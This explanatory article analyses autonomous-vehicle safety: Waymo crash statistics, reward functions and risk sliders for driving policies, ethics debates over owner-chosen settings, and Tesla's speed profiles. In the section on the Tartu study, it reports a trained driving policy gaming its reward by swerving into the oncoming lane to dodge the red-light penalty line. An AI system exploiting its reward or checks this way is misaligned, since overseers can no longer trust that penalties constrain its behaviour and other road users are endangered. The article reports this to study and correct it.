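Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistical test. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, at the rate of 0.022 per million miles that Teoh and colleagues found.

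Waymo's driverless cars were in at least two fatal crashes. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first, in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when an SUV hit them at high speed, and one person died in the pile-up. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* describes the other, in Tempe, Arizona, where a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a second car then hit the motorcycle.

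Neither crash appears to have been Waymo's fault, but both count, as they would for a human driver. With two fatal crashes, the upper bound on the fatal crash rate is 0.023 per million miles, slightly above the human rate. The record is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show at the 95% level that Waymo's cars are in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. There may also have been more than two fatal crashes.

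These figures don't include a later death in Dallas, which is not one of the five areas. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car struck a man there in August, and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane.

### Limits of the record

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. The five areas also get very little snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. A privately owned car would have to handle rural and unmapped roads, snow and freeways, so its designer can't assume the same reductions.

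Empty cars also complicate the comparison. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This answers doubts about the injury figures well, but it doesn't account for the extra driving. If a robotaxi travels almost two miles for every mile with a passenger, it has up to 1.34 injury crashes per million passenger-carrying miles, which is about 64% below the human benchmark, compared with 82% for all miles driven.

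None of this can be credited to a reward function, because Waymo has not published one. Its cars also have many other protections, any of which could lower the crash rate even if the crash penalty were badly wrong. For example, the cars keep to the speed limit, can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations, and run only software that has passed a review of the vehicle, its driving and the fleet's operations.

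An engineer can find out what the penalty contributes only by changing it and keeping everything else the same, as Distelzweig and colleagues did when they cut the collision weight to a tenth. No robotaxi company has published such an experiment on real roads, and one that made the cars more dangerous would be hard to justify.

### Simulating the dangerous moments

A designer can get a rough crash rate before launch by simulating dangerous scenes far more often than they occur, then correcting for how rare they are:

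crash rate = sum over all scenes of (times the scene occurs per km on real roads × share of simulated runs that end in a crash)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in every 100,000 km of real driving. The designer simulates 10,000 such moments, and the car hits the pedestrian in 20 of them, or 0.2%. This scene therefore adds one crash per 50 million km. Human drivers hit a pedestrian about once in 20 million km on roads other than freeways, so this scene alone would cause pedestrian crashes at 40% of the human rate. At ten seconds each, the 10,000 runs amount to 28 hours of simulated driving. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Shuo Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that a more sophisticated version of this approach made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

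The estimated crash rate depends on how often the designer thinks each scene occurs. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the designer thinks, the true rate of those crashes is three times the estimate, and a scene nobody thought of adds nothing to the estimate. The test should also include kinds of drivers that were not in the policy's training, because policies trained by self-play can do much worse among them.

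Engineers can also replay real crashes in simulation. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its simulated car. The car avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

Replays of human crashes are a good way to check whether a car repeats human mistakes, but they are poor evidence of its crash rate. Every case is one in which a person failed, and an average driver put in the same situation again would often avoid the crash. A car that often braked needlessly might also do very well in replays while causing new crashes behind it. Waymo therefore also compares its car with a model of an attentive driver, which is a harder standard than the people who crashed.

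### Comparing the crash mix with the severity weights

The severity weights in the worked example are based on the human mix of crashes, but an automated car's mix can be very different. Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17% of injury crashes in Waymo's human benchmark but 48% of Waymo's own. The share of injury crashes that are between vehicles at intersections is 39% in the benchmark and 8% for Waymo.

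Jang found similar differences across all the companies that report to the federal government. Jang compared shares of crashes instead of crash rates, which requires no mileage data but can't show whether the cars crash less. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across the path of an oncoming one was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for automated cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other drivers ran into the automated car about eight times as often as it ran into them.

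The companies write the crash reports themselves, and Jang used a language model to sort them by type. Jang checked the model on 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, and the model's classification matched in only seven. Jang therefore based the rear-end figure on the contact points. The turning result is less certain, because the federal data cannot be used to check directly how well the model recognised turning crashes.

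These differences matter for the simulator. If its other cars never hit the car being trained, the designer will miss the most common kind of injury crash and can't learn whether abrupt braking makes it more frequent. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Parked cars can also cause harm. Among 45 serious Waymo crashes in an earlier Understanding AI review, three happened when a passenger opened a door into someone's path, and two of those three were among the seven crashes with significant injuries. A reward function that scores only the driving leaves out such crashes, although where the car stops affects their risk.

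The weights can also be applied to Waymo's crash record. If the two known deaths are among Waymo's three most serious crashes, the lesser injuries add 0.0049 deaths or their equivalent per million miles, the two deaths add 0.0074, and everything else adds about 0.001. The total is 0.013, roughly a third of the 0.0378 for human drivers on American surface streets. More than half of the total comes from the two deaths, so one more death would raise it by over a quarter. Injury and airbag crashes are more useful for judging whether a new release is better than the last one, because there are enough of them to compare.

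### Tests for a reward function and its policy

The first four tests need only the reward function and the training settings. The others need a trained policy.

1. Calculate the crash rate at which driving and parking score the same, for each kind of crash, and compare it with a benchmark that counts the same events.
2. Score a trip that ends in a crash halfway. It should score below staying parked.
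3. Work out how much crash risk the function accepts to save one minute, and ask whether you would defend that figure to a cyclist.
4. Check the penalty that reaches the learning algorithm after clipping, standardisation and discounting.
5. Raise and lower the collision weight tenfold, retraining if necessary. If neither crashes nor speed change, something other than the penalty is determining the risk.
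6. Estimate the crash rate with scenes at their real frequencies and in unfamiliar traffic, separately for pedestrians, cyclists and people in vehicles. Report the upper bound beside the estimate.
7. Compare the types and severities of the simulated crashes with those assumed in the weights, and recalculate any average penalty if they differ.
8. Before launch, write down how many crashes would stop the programme. A car that matched the human average of 3.32 police-reported crashes per million miles would have eight or more in its first million only 2% of the time.
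9. Repeat the policy tests after every software release, and for every risk setting the car offers.

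## How an owner's risk setting can be built

A risk setting lets an owner or passenger change how a car trades safety against speed, or its occupants' safety against other people's. It might be a slider from "calm" to "brisk", or a set of named driving profiles like those in Tesla's cars. Its effect depends on which numbers it changes, so two sliders with the same labels could lead to very different crash rates.

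### What a slider could change

Many published designs change the car's driving style, including its speed, the gap it leaves and how readily it changes lanes. In *STAGE* (2026), the driver enters a style value and adjusts it until the car drives the way they like. The system learns this scale from comparisons of how aggressive different drives are, and a policy trained by imitation takes the value as an input. A higher value means more aggressive driving, but the values on a style scale like this don't correspond to fixed crash rates.

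A slider could instead change how heavily a crash is penalized relative to lost time. If an owner doubles the crash penalty and changes nothing else, the car accepts half as much added risk to save a minute. Or the slider could change how much the occupants' safety counts compared with that of people outside the car, though an owner might never notice this change from the ride.

In practice, a preference for faster trips is hard to separate from a tolerance for smaller safety margins. *Drive My Way* (2026) converts a passenger's instruction into weights on safety, efficiency and comfort, and into a preferred speed and comfort limits. The same instruction also sets the minimum time to collision that the safety reward requires. A passenger who only wants to arrive sooner could therefore also get smaller safety margins.

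### Reward conditioning, step by step

Reward conditioning means training one policy on many sets of reward weights and giving it the weights as an input. It works like this:

1. At the start of each simulated run, the training program draws random weights w₁, w₂, … for every car.
2. It scores each car with that car's own weights, so the reward at each step is r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. Each x measures one thing, such as a collision or harsh braking, and penalties are negative.
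3. The network receives the weights along with the positions and speeds of everything nearby.
4. Training raises the average return across all the weights. The best action at a narrow gap depends on the weights, so the network learns to use them.
5. When the car is in use, an engineer or owner chooses one set of weights. The network itself stays the same.

Distelzweig and colleagues use ten weights, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses twelve numbers, each rescaled to between −1 and 1. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues explain that each car in Gigaflow receives only its own weights, so it has to learn to cope with reckless drivers it can't identify. This makes random weights useful in training even for a team that will use only one setting.

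The policy can't be relied on outside the range of weights it trained with. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, the collision weight runs from 0 to 3. If someone entered the 485,000 points that match the average human crash rate, the rescaled input would be about 323,000 instead of at most 1, and the network's behavior would be unpredictable. Training with weights drawn evenly between 0 and 485,000 wouldn't work well, because 99.8% of the cars would get a weight above 1,000 and might learn to stay parked. A designer who wants a realistic penalty on the slider would probably have to space the training weights by factors of ten and add the larger ones as the driving improves.

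### Multi-objective learning and separate policies

Reward conditioning adds the weighted terms together before the policy learns from them, while multi-objective learning keeps them separate. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a car in the CARLA simulator with five rewards. One covers basic driving, including collisions, leaving the road and speeding, and the user can't change it. The user weights the other four: aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency.

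Keeping the rewards separate lets the program take driving recorded under a preference for comfort and score it again for someone in a hurry, without repeating the simulation.

Adjusting the style weights changed how the car drove, as intended. At a T-junction, it reached about 4.1 m/s with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 m/s with all of it on comfort. Its sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² in the comfort setting and peaked at 4.2 m/s² in the aggressive one. But the car drove poorly overall, completing 57% of its routes on average, and the task did not take traffic lights into account.

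Surmann and colleagues averaged the collision rates over all preferences, which could hide a dangerous setting. Their fixed collision penalty doesn't guarantee a fixed level of risk, because the aggressiveness reward gives points for hard acceleration and sharp turning. The car will probably accept more risk if a risky manoeuvre earns more points.

The remaining option is to train a separate policy for each setting. Engineers can then test each policy separately, and an owner can't select an untested point between two settings. But three settings take three training runs, and the policies don't share experience. The extra training may be acceptable for a car with three or four named modes. The Tartu policies each took eight to ten days to train on a single graphics processor, though a policy fit for real roads would take far more. A compromise that needs less training is to train one conditioned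 policy and limit owners to a few tested settings.

### What the weights did in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues checked whether their randomised weights made the cars drive differently. They recorded events during the last tenth of their better policy's training, when 32 cars at a time drove within a 200-metre square of the city.

The control for lane position worked over almost its whole range. Each car had a preferred distance from the lane's centre, up to 0.3 metres to either side, and most cars drove very close to their preferred line. Raising the weight for hitting the road edge above 0.25 made no difference, so three quarters of that slider would have no effect.

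The collision weight mattered most when it was very low. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a weight below 0.1. Since the weights were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, only about 19% of pairs would include such a car. If the 49% includes collisions between two low-weight cars, pairs with at least one collided about four times as often as pairs with none. This may overstate the effect, because a collision ended the run only for cars with a weight of 0.5 or more, so a low-weight car could go on to hit something else.

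The other car's collision weight made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one driver can do alone. An owner who set the collision weight very low would therefore endanger nearby drivers, who couldn't fully protect themselves by driving carefully.

Sisask and colleagues tested their policy with every penalty weight at its maximum, the most cautious setting their controls allow. The simulator marks a red light with a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and a car loses points if it touches the line. Even at this setting, the policy sometimes pulled into the oncoming lane, drove past the end of the line and crossed the junction without a penalty.

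This trick accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed. Most of the rest came from a mismatch between simulators, because CARLA also counts a car that has crossed the line but hasn't fully entered the junction when the light turns red. A higher red-light weight can't stop the trick, since the penalty never applies. Sisask and colleagues propose another penalty for driving through the junction while the light is red.

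A slider also cannot add behaviour that the reward function leaves out. The Tartu function has no term for giving way to pedestrians. In 64 staged scenes with a pedestrian on a crosswalk, the policy drove across in front of them 15% of the time. When the pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, it stopped in only 39% of cases. The function also had no reward for stopping at stop signs, and in 14% of the 117 violations the researchers watched, the policy failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

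### A careful setting and a changing label

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, from June 2026, trains with random reward weights but uses one fixed "careful-driver" setting after training. This setting puts the weights for collisions, leaving the road, harsh movements and red lights at their maximum. But the weight for speeding is zero, and the speed limit is 5 metres per second (18 km/h) above the highest speed in the human recording. The zero weight probably did little harm in simulation, because the simulator caps speed at the limit, but a buyer might not expect these speed settings from a careful driver.

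The camera-based student receives the same weights as the teacher it copies, so the control can carry over from exact positions to images. But the tests on real-world scenes use only the careful setting, so they don't show how other settings would perform. In these tests, caution was a drawback on the hardest level of one benchmark, where other drivers behave most aggressively. The careful car often gave way until it got stuck, and it scored 21.6 out of 100, against 32.5 for a faster policy trained on human driving.

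*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used driving styles to correct this kind of hesitation. It started with a conditioned policy that had trained for 100 billion steps. In difficult traffic, that policy ran out of time in 23% of tests and caused a collision in about 4%. When the policy failed a task in training, the program returned to an earlier moment and tried again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive.

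The program kept a retry only if the car reached its goal and no other vehicle had a new or earlier crash. It then repeated the successful attempt with fresh randomness, and the network learned to drive that way under its normal setting. The table shows the share of tests with an at-fault collision in 1,000 busy scenes with eight kinds of surrounding traffic.

| Policy | Normal | Halfway | Aggressive |
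|---|---|---|---|
| Before extra training | 3.75% | 4.03% | 4.38% |
| After ordinary extra training | 2.17% | 2.75% | 3.12% |
| After CounterPlay | 2.57% | 1.79% | 1.92% |

Before the extra CounterPlay training, more aggressive settings led to more collisions, as an owner would expect. Afterwards, the normal setting had the highest collision rate of the three. The aggressive setting's rate varied by about half a point between training runs, so it may not be lower than the normal setting's, but the halfway setting looks safer than normal.

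In a separate comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the network to copy aggressive driving under the normal setting, which then had a collision rate of 4.46%. A label such as "normal" therefore does not correspond to a fixed level of risk, and a software update could reverse the order of the settings without changing anything on the owner's screen.

### How far a larger penalty slows the car

A simple model shows what the price of a crash should do to speed. Suppose the time cost per kilometre is a/v, where v is the speed, and the expected crash cost is C × b × v⁴, where C is the penalty. The constants a and b set the value of time and the level of danger. The total cost is lowest where its slope is zero:

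−a/v² + 4Cbv³ = 0

v = (a / 4bC)^(1/5)

The best speed therefore varies as C^(−1/5). Doubling the penalty multiplies speed by 2^(−1/5), or about 0.87, a 13% reduction. Crash risk varies as v⁴, so it falls by 43%. The table applies this to a car that would otherwise drive at 60 km/h.

| Crash penalty | Chosen speed | Risk of a fatal crash per km |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 95 km/h | 6.3 times as high |
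| Half | 69 km/h | 1.7 times as high |
| Original | 60 km/h | – |
| Double | 52 km/h | 43% lower |
| Ten times | 38 km/h | 84% lower |

The fourth power comes from Nilsson's 2004 thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*. In it, fatal crashes vary as the fourth power of average traffic speed, fatal and serious crashes together as the cube, and all injury crashes as the square. In *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) found higher exponents of 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes, using data at least partly from after 2000.

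The exponent affects the speed more than the risk. With an exponent of 2, doubling the penalty cuts speed by 21% and risk by 37%. With 5.5, it cuts speed by 10% and risk by 44%. Elvik and colleagues found that an exponential curve, in which deaths rise by about 8% for each extra km/h, also fits well. On that curve, doubling the penalty slows a car from 60 km/h to 54 and cuts its risk by 38%. In all these versions, doubling the penalty cuts risk by somewhat less than half.

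The model has serious limits for a single automated car. Its 18 estimates for deaths all came from changes in speed limits or enforcement that altered the speed of traffic as a whole, whereas a slider changes the speed of one car. For individual drivers, Elvik and colleagues reanalysed three Australian studies and found a similar but perhaps slightly weaker relationship. Those studies didn't account for differences between fast and slow drivers, such as age or temperament.

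The effect of speed also depends on the type of road and the kind of crash. Elvik's earlier review, *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety* (2009), drew on 526 estimates from 115 studies and found that changes in speed have smaller effects in urban areas than in rural ones. Slowing down does little to prevent another driver from running into the car at a red light, but it may be very effective when the car needs time to see a child and brake.

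A speed limit can also make part of the slider useless. If the car would choose 60 km/h but the limit is 50, it drives at 50, and the penalty has to rise about 2.5-fold before it drives any slower.

### Turning up the passenger's safety

The same thing can happen with the weight on the occupants. In the earlier example, a car overtaking a cyclist as a lorry approaches can choose among four positions. Suppose a slider multiplies the passenger's risk by k. With k at 1, the car passes the cyclist at 1.0 metre, and it stays there for any k from 0.8 to 10.2.

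At a setting just above 10.2, the car moves to 0.7 metres. The passenger's risk falls from 1.0 to 0.5 units, and the cyclist's rises from 8.4 to 13.5. An owner could turn the slider up tenfold, see no change in this situation, and then shift far more risk onto the cyclist with one further notch. A car with more positions available would move more gradually, but it would add just as much risk to the cyclist for each unit it spared the passenger.

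Liu and colleagues built a planner with an "ethical knob" of this kind, intended to suit moral preferences in different regions. In their simulations, overall risk was lowest at the neutral setting, as expected, because weighting risks equally amounts to minimizing their total.

### A slider with limits

The safest design fixes the penalties for serious injury and death, the weight on other people's safety and the rules about red lights, and lets the owner adjust only comfort and pace. Surmann and colleagues separate their rewards in roughly this way, but fixing the crash penalty is not enough by itself. In the speed model, only the ratio of the value of time (a) to the crash penalty (C) matters, so doubling the value of time has the same effect as halving the crash penalty. Either change raises speed by 15% and the risk of a fatal crash by 74%.

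A comfort penalty can interfere with safety by making a car lose more points for braking than for crashing. In the Tartu function, a car with the maximum comfort weight loses 0.01 points for every tenth of a second of hard braking. Stopping from 36 km/h at the simulator's maximum of 4 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds, so the car loses 0.25 points. With a collision weight of 0.1, it loses only 0.2 points for hitting another vehicle at that speed. Using a full-size crash penalty or switching off the comfort penalty in emergencies removes this problem.

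*RESPOND* (2025) has a more explicit safeguard. It applies the user's preferences only when its risk score is below 0.75, so they can't override its response to danger. It learns these preferences from feedback, and about 20 examples are enough to learn a consistent style. However, the safeguard depends on an accurate risk score and may act too late. If the user prefers short gaps, the car may already be following closely when the car ahead brakes and the score rises.

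A designer should make every position on the risk slider meet the crash-rate limits. A few fixed positions are easier to check than a continuous scale, because each position needs its own evidence. If owners divide their driving evenly among five positions, evidence for each builds up five times more slowly than it would for a single setting. Plotting speed and crashes against the setting would show where moving the slider has no effect and where a setting meant to be more cautious leads to faster driving or more crashes.

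The limits leave little room for going faster. If the fastest setting may raise the risk of a fatal crash by at most 10%, the fourth-power model allows only 2.4% more speed, which saves about 42 seconds on a half-hour trip. Driving 10% slower than the standard setting adds just over three minutes to that trip and cuts the risk by about a third. A slider with suitable limits would therefore give owners far more choice over comfort and slower driving than over arriving early.

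## Whether owners should control the risk setting

An owner who sets a car to drive faster, or to protect its passengers first, also changes the risk to people who had no say in the choice. Philosophers and lawyers have debated who should choose these settings since at least 2014. Most of their examples are rare emergencies in which somebody will die whatever the car does. The settings now on sale affect speed and lane changes on every trip, so an argument that holds for emergencies may not hold for these settings.

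### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a control with three settings for whom a car protects in an unavoidable crash. An altruist car always sacrifices its own passengers to save people outside, and an egoist car always saves its passengers. An impartial car counts every life equally and minimises deaths, breaking ties by a preset rule or at random. The user could change the setting from trip to trip, for instance when a child is aboard.

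They work out how the law might treat a car with this knob in three emergencies, compared with a human driver and a car whose maker has set the choice in advance.

| Staying on course kills | Swerving kills | Human driver who stays on course | Maker who programs the car to stay on course | Owner with the knob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several pedestrians | One passer-by | Justifiable, as letting people die instead of killing | Doubtful, because the programmer deliberately chose more deaths | The car must minimise deaths at every setting |
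| One pedestrian | The passenger | Excused by necessity | Depends on the country | Necessity may excuse the egoist setting |
| Several pedestrians | The passenger | Excused by necessity | Unjustifiable anywhere | Necessity may excuse the egoist setting |

The defence of necessity excuses someone who harms another to escape a present danger of serious injury. They must not have caused the danger or have another way to avoid it, and the harm must be proportionate to it. A driver can use this defence because their own life is at stake, but a programmer in an office is in no danger and cannot. Contissa and colleagues think the knob would restore the defence by returning the choice to someone in the car. They expect an egoist setting to raise the owner's insurance premium, and the owner might still have to pay compensation.

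A weak point in this analysis is that it treats the timing of the owner's choice differently across the three emergencies, a distinction a court might not draw. The owner always sets the knob long before any danger arises. In the first emergency, Contissa and colleagues hold this against the owner, because a choice made in advance can't count as merely letting people die. In the other two, they accept that the owner was protecting their own life, although the danger was no more present when the owner chose.

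They also describe a continuous knob, whose position x, between 0 and 1, sets the weight on the passenger's life. The other person's life gets a weight of 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by that person's probability of death and takes the path with the lower result. Suppose swerving gives the passenger a 50% chance of dying and staying on course gives a pedestrian a 90% chance. With x at 0.6, swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and staying scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying were 70%, staying would score 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

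With x at 0.95, the car would accept the certain death of a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and they want legislators or courts to decide how much selfishness to allow. If the knob permits an illegal choice, they would hold both its maker and the user liable.

The ratio x/(1 − x) weights the passenger's risk, as the slider did in the earlier example of a car overtaking a cyclist. That car moved closer to the cyclist once the weight exceeded 10.2, which corresponds to a knob position x of about 0.91.

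### Autonomy and blame

The philosopher Jason Millar defends the owner's choice with a thought experiment. A car approaches a narrow mountain tunnel when a child falls in front of the entrance. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its owner. A maker that programs the car to save the owner may violate the conscience of someone who would rather die than kill a child. Millar compares this to a doctor overriding a patient's wishes about a medical implant, and concludes that designers should leave such decisions to the user wherever they reasonably can.

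The comparison with medicine fits the altruist setting, because an owner who accepts more danger to spare a stranger is risking their own life, as a patient does. It fits the egoist setting poorly, because the owner in the tunnel is also deciding what happens to the child, while a patient who refuses treatment doesn't endanger other patients. Other passengers complicate even the altruist setting, since they may not have agreed to the sacrifice.

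Another argument for letting owners choose concerns responsibility. When an autonomous machine harms someone, it can be hard to find a person who deserves the blame. In *Customizable Ethics Settings for Building Resilience and Narrowing the Responsibility Gap*, Soltanzadeh, Galliott and Jevglevskaja (2020) argue that settings chosen by users help close this gap, because a particular person made the decision.

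Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, sees the same transfer of responsibility to consumers as a reason to reject adjustable ethics. He made this argument in a 2014 *Wired* essay, which Big Think's *An Ethics Meter Next to the Odometer?* reports. He also doubts that the transfer would protect the maker, because a victim could still sue the company for writing an algorithm that made the victim a target and for letting the owner select it.

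Lin seems right that the maker remains responsible when owners choose the risk setting. An owner picks from a menu and can't know what a setting will do at a particular junction, whereas the company can simulate each one millions of times. Blaming the owner might formally close the responsibility gap, but the owner knew less than the company about how the car would behave.

### Free choice as a prisoner's dilemma

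Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that owners would be safer if nobody could choose their car's risk setting. They compared free choice to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone is worse off if all act selfishly than if all cooperate.

The overtaking example has this structure. Suppose two owners each drive and cycle equally often, and each overtakes the other. Risks are given in expected deaths per billion passes. An impartial car leaves the cyclist 1.0 metre, which gives its passenger a risk of 1.0 and the cyclist a risk of 8.4. A passenger-first car leaves 0.7 metres, which gives its passenger a risk of 0.5 and the cyclist a risk of 13.5. Each owner's total is their risk as a passenger in their own car plus their risk as a cyclist beside the other's. The first number in each cell is owner A's total and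 the second is owner B's.

| | B's car is impartial | B's car puts its passenger first |
|---|---|---|
| A's car is impartial | 9.4, 9.4 | 14.5, 8.9 |
| A's car puts its passenger first | 8.9, 14.5 | 14.0, 14.0 |

Whatever the other does, A and B can each lower their own risk by 0.5 units by switching to passenger-first. If both switch, each one's risk rises by 49%, from 9.4 to 14.0. Gogoll and Müller expect even well-meaning owners to switch once they notice that selfish ones are taking advantage of them. They therefore want governments to require every car to use the same setting, one that minimises harm to everyone affected.

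Leaving the decision to manufacturers would not solve the problem. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to make manufacturers favour passengers, because passengers buy or rent the cars.

The table treats all owners as equal, but real road users differ. If every car puts its passenger first, someone who cycles and never drives goes from 8.4 units to 13.5 and has no setting to change. Someone who overtakes cyclists more than 10.2 times for each time a car overtakes them on a bicycle is safer, and many drivers never cycle at all. A mandatory setting is therefore not in every owner's interest, at least for this manoeuvre, and Gogoll and Müller's appeal to self-interest won't persuade those drivers. The better reason for the rule is that it prevents the most harm and protects people who have no setting of their own.

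In *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bracanović argues against both letting owners choose a setting and making one mandatory. Owners who choose a selfish setting treat other people merely as means to their own survival. A mandatory setting lets the state treat people merely as means when it sacrifices them to save a greater number, and it takes a moral decision away from the individual. Bracanović also compares a mandatory setting to a lottery that kills healthy people for their organs. Even if it saved lives, the fear it spread might outweigh the benefit. Bracanović would give cars no rule for choosing one life over another.

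A designer could follow this advice and leave ethics out of the software for the last second before an unavoidable crash, for instance by having the car brake in its lane. The advice doesn't help with ordinary driving, because a car that overtakes a cyclist has to take some position in the road, and each position divides the risk differently.

### From emergencies to everyday speed

A pace setting lets the owner save time. It also slightly changes the risk to third parties on every trip, whereas an emergency setting might never matter in the life of the car.

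An owner who drives the American average of 13,700 miles a year at 30 miles per hour would save about 22 hours a year by choosing a setting that is 5% faster. That time is worth roughly $470 at the official value of time for one person. If fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of speed, as in the earlier model, the owner's yearly chance of being in one rises by about 1 in 20,000. With one death per fatal crash, the added risk costs about $710 at the official value of preventing a death. Half of this risk is assumed to fall on people in the car and half on people outside.

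The owner then gains time worth $470 and takes on $350 of personal risk, for a net gain of $120. People outside the car bear the other $350 of risk. If two owners each bear the third-party risk from the other's car and both choose the faster setting, each loses $230 a year. Neither has a selfish reason to slow down, so they face the same dilemma. The even split of deaths is a guess, and counting injuries would make the faster setting look worse for everyone.

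On a single 10 km trip, the added risk to people outside the car is about 1 in 90 million, far too small for the owner to notice. But a million such owners would be in about 50 more fatal crashes a year. Gogoll and Müller's argument therefore also applies to speed, following distance and gaps in traffic, wherever the owner gets the benefit and others bear part of the risk.

The case against free choice is in one way stronger for speed than for whose life counts. An owner can't justify a fast setting by necessity, because they are in no danger and can avoid the harm by arriving later. The case is weaker in another way, because people value time very differently. An owner hurrying to a hospital loses more from a uniform pace than one on a Sunday drive. Unlike an impartial rule about whose life counts, a single mandatory speed might waste information about how much each owner values time.

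Owners can have plenty of choice over how smoothly the car brakes and, within reason, how slowly it drives without raising the dilemma. Slower driving delays the people behind but rarely endangers them.

### What people say they want

*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports online surveys that found the conflict between public and private preferences. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But people preferred to ride in cars that protected their own passengers. Participants also rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 59 if the government did not require such sacrifices and 21 if it did.

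*Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated version of the paper, lists three aims that manufacturers and regulators may be unable to meet at the same time: being consistent, avoiding public outrage and not discouraging buyers. In a poll that Bracanović cites, 64% of participants said they would sacrifice a child to save themselves.

In a survey in Britain and Japan, most British respondents wanted to buy a car that would save the most lives or save their own family, while Japanese respondents preferred one that saved pedestrians. In both countries, people were less willing to buy a car with a mandatory setting than one that let them choose. The researchers concluded that giving owners some choice might be best, since the number of people who switch to safer cars could matter more than the setting they use.

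Simple arithmetic supports that argument. Suppose an impartial automated car does a fifth of the harm a human driver does, and a passenger-first car does 49% more harm than the impartial one, as in the table. Replacing a human driver with the impartial car then prevents 80% of the harm, and replacing one with the passenger-first car prevents 70%. Even if every owner chose passenger-first, free choice would prevent more harm in total than requiring the impartial setting if it attracted at least 14% more buyers.

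The surveys are weak evidence that restricting the owner's choice of setting would put buyers off. Participants were reacting to a car that might kill them by design, and a limit on how fast the car drives is a much milder restriction. A control over comfort and pace might attract most of the buyers that a passenger-first setting would.

Passengers may want a car that drives more calmly than they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Chandrayee Basu and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a driving simulator. Participants tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, although they believed the style they chose was their own. A car that copied its owner would therefore often drive more aggressively than the owner wanted. The study was small and none of its participants were running late for work, so it provides little evidence about what passengers want during rush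 hour.

### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla already lets drivers adjust the pace of its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, which steers, brakes and accelerates but requires a human driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. In the autumn of 2025 it had five profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Mad Max drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, according to the release note in Electrek's *Tesla brings back ‘Mad Max’ ‘Full Self-Driving’ mode that ignores speed limits*. Tesla first introduced a mode with that name in 2018, for an earlier system.

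Magid, in *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, tested four of the five settings on a Model 3. Only Sloth stayed within the speed limit. Chill went a couple of miles per hour over it, and Standard went 5 to 10 over. Hurry reached 75 mph on a freeway with a 65 mph limit. Magid did not try Mad Max, but SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* (2025) describes a user's video of it doing 84 mph in a 65 mph zone.

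By the fourth-power rule, driving at 75 mph instead of 65 mph raises the risk of a fatal crash by about 77%. It saves two and a half minutes over 20 miles. The increase in risk could be smaller for a single car that keeps pace with fast traffic.

Magid also drove past a school in Standard, after checking that no children were around. The screen showed a limit of 20 miles per hour, but the car drove at 30. On the German injury curve given earlier, an adult pedestrian struck at 30 is about four times as likely to die as one struck at 20. A car also needs more than twice the braking distance at 30 as at 20.

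The same update stopped drivers from setting a maximum speed with the scroll wheel, which now only switches profiles. Phil Duan, a Tesla engineer, had written that in such a system "almost all user inputs are considered errors". Owners can still choose a profile that breaks the speed limit, but the only ways to keep to the limit are to pick Sloth or drive manually. The name Standard makes this worse, because a buyer would naturally assume that profile is the recommended and lawful one.

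In 2022, US regulators forced Tesla to recall nearly 54,000 cars because their software could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when it detected no other traffic or pedestrians nearby. The rolling stop was part of some optional driving profiles, and Tesla disabled it with a software update. The recall shows that a regulator can treat a setting as a safety defect even when the driver has agreed to it and remains in charge.

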